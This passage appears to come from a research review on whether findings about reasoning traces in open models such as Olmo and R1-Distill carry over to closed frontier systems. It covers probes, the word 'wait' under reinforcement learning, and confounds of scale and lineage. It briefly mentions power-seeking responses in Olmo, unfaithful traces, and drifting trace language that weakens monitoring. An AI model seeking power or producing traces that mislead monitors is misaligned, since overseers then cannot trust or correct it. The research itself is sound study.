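*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in a model's working and trained probes to predict how the model would continue, such as whether it would carry an error forward. The probes were developed on Google's Gemma. New probes trained for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 5 points lower, and errors were again easiest to detect in the middle layers. This is only weak evidence that the findings carry over to reasoning models, because the altered steps came after the thinking trace, in the model's written-up solution. The model also scored 38.5% on GSM8K in this set-up, against about 85% in DeepSeek's own tests, so something about the set-up probably interfered with how the model normally works.

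Kou and colleagues provide the broadest test because they compared training methods as well as finished models. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a base model that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it. The exception, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. This is easier to explain if models copy the words in their training traces than if they learn "wait" because it is uniquely useful for reasoning.

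The effect of reinforcement learning on how often a model uses a word the base model already uses replicates much less well. The rate more than doubled over Olmo's RL-Zero run but rose by about a third in a similar run by Xiaomi on its MiMo base model. When Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo base model for 400 steps with their own reinforcement-learning recipe, the rate fell slightly. It is still unknown why the two Olmo runs differ, but a penalty for drifting from a reference model can't be the reason, because neither recipe uses one. The claim that reinforcement learning increases backtracking is therefore too broad even for a single base model.

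Sampling settings can also determine whether an effect seems to replicate. At the standard settings Kou and colleagues used for this series, the final RL-Zero model wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. When they made sampling less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, the same model's rate rose about sixfold, to 76.5, and 29% of responses reached the length limit.

A larger problem is that the model families in these comparisons are not independent. Olmo 3 Think was trained on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on R1's traces and shares a base model with QwQ-32B. The three models in Cheng and colleagues' study thus have teachers or ancestors in common. If all three represent confidence in a similar way, that could be because any good reasoner needs to, or because they learned from related text. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether reasoning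 traces are faithful in 12 models from nine families, including two Olmo models. Such a broad panel guards against the quirks of one architecture, but the models' training histories may still overlap.

With public data, researchers could run a fairer test by taking two open base models with no thinking traces in their training data, applying the same reinforcement learning to each, and looking for the same direction in both. If the direction appeared in both, it could not have come from a common teacher model.

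### The gap to closed frontier systems

The main reason to expect open results to apply to closed systems is that their training methods are similar. Frontier developers also train transformers on web text, code and worked solutions, and use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo also has a direct connection to a closed model: OpenAI's o4-mini wrote part of its midtraining traces, so some of Olmo's visible habits come from that model. Kou and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent over reinforcement learning. Similarly, "wait" grew more common and lost its usual form in RL-Zero. This similarity suggests that long training with rewards on answers can change the language of frontier models too.

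Similar text is weaker evidence that two models work the same way internally. A student model that imitates a teacher's traces may produce the same words through a different computation. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the distilled model backtracks much as the other two do but lacks their link between confidence and stopping.

Changing only the size of a model can reverse a finding. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the correct program from a short list, removing one ingredient of reinforcement learning at a time. For the smallest models, learning from their own current responses mattered most, and thinking traces added little. At 14 billion parameters, the traces became essential, while a DPO version that did not keep generating new responses performed nearly as well as the full method with less than a fifth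 of the compute. They did not study internal mechanisms, but if the most important ingredient changes within a tenfold increase in size, a mechanism found in a 7B model may well have a different role in a far larger one.

Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any token. Its distilled versions do not use this design, so a mechanistic result on one of them may not hold for R1. In a mixture-of-experts model, a confidence direction might exist and affect backtracking only when the router sends the token to certain experts. Patching activations from one run into another could then change which experts are used as well as the information they receive, and the researcher would need to separate the two effects.

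The length of reinforcement learning matters because some changes come late. In Olmo 3 7B Think, power-seeking responses fell clearly below the SFT level only after step 800, and RL-Zero dropped the comma from "wait" after step 1,000. A study that stopped at step 400 would have missed both changes. Developers of closed models rarely publish how long they train, but if their runs are many times longer, the Olmo runs may show only the early changes.

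Tool use could change the mechanism that makes a model backtrack. Olmo's reinforcement learning mostly rewards a single written response, so when the model backtracks, the cause has to come from its processing of its own trace. An agent that runs code also gets error messages, and it can learn to backtrack whenever a test fails, without any internal estimate of confidence. Researchers might find Olmo's confidence direction in such an agent and still be wrong about what makes it backtrack.

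New open models may narrow some of these gaps. Ai2's next Olmo, which was in pretraining in October 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model, and K2 Horizon includes two. IFM reports that the largest K2 Horizon model scores 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 75.7 to 80.9% for the three closed models on its results page. Those are not the strongest closed models, and the gap is much wider on a set of frontier physics problems (8.6% against 16.9 to 22.9%). Still, if IFM releases the promised checkpoints and data, researchers could study how a large tool-using model develops without relying entirely on extrapolation from 7B models.

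Until then, counterexamples carry over best. The zero-RL models show that accuracy can rise by more than 40 points with almost no use of "wait". This refutes the general inference from more "wait" to more reasoning, in any model. Warnings about measurement carry over for the same reason. If a word's meaning drifts between two checkpoints of one small open model, people monitoring a frontier model can't safely assume that the word means the same thing after an update.

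Claims that a mechanism exists are the next most likely to carry over, especially if researchers have found it in model families trained on different data and can explain why training would favour it. It is reasonable to expect frontier models to have some internal confidence signal that affects when they stop, but much less reasonable to expect it in the same relative layer or with the same strength, because these details varied so much between Olmo and Qwen.

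Claims about where a behavior originated in training are the least likely to carry over to other models. "Wait" entered Olmo in midtraining and R1-Distill in SFT because those are the stages where Ai2 and DeepSeek added thinking traces. The developer of a closed model may have added them at any stage, or may have started from a model that produced its own traces, and no measurement on Olmo can show which.

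Closed developers could answer some of these questions without publishing weights or data, because they have their own checkpoints. Kou and colleagues' planted-error test needs only sampled text, so a developer could run it at intervals during reinforcement learning and publish how often each checkpoint reconsiders after an error and how often it does so after correct work. Outsiders can't easily do this because they have only the released version, and several developers show users a summary instead of the full trace.
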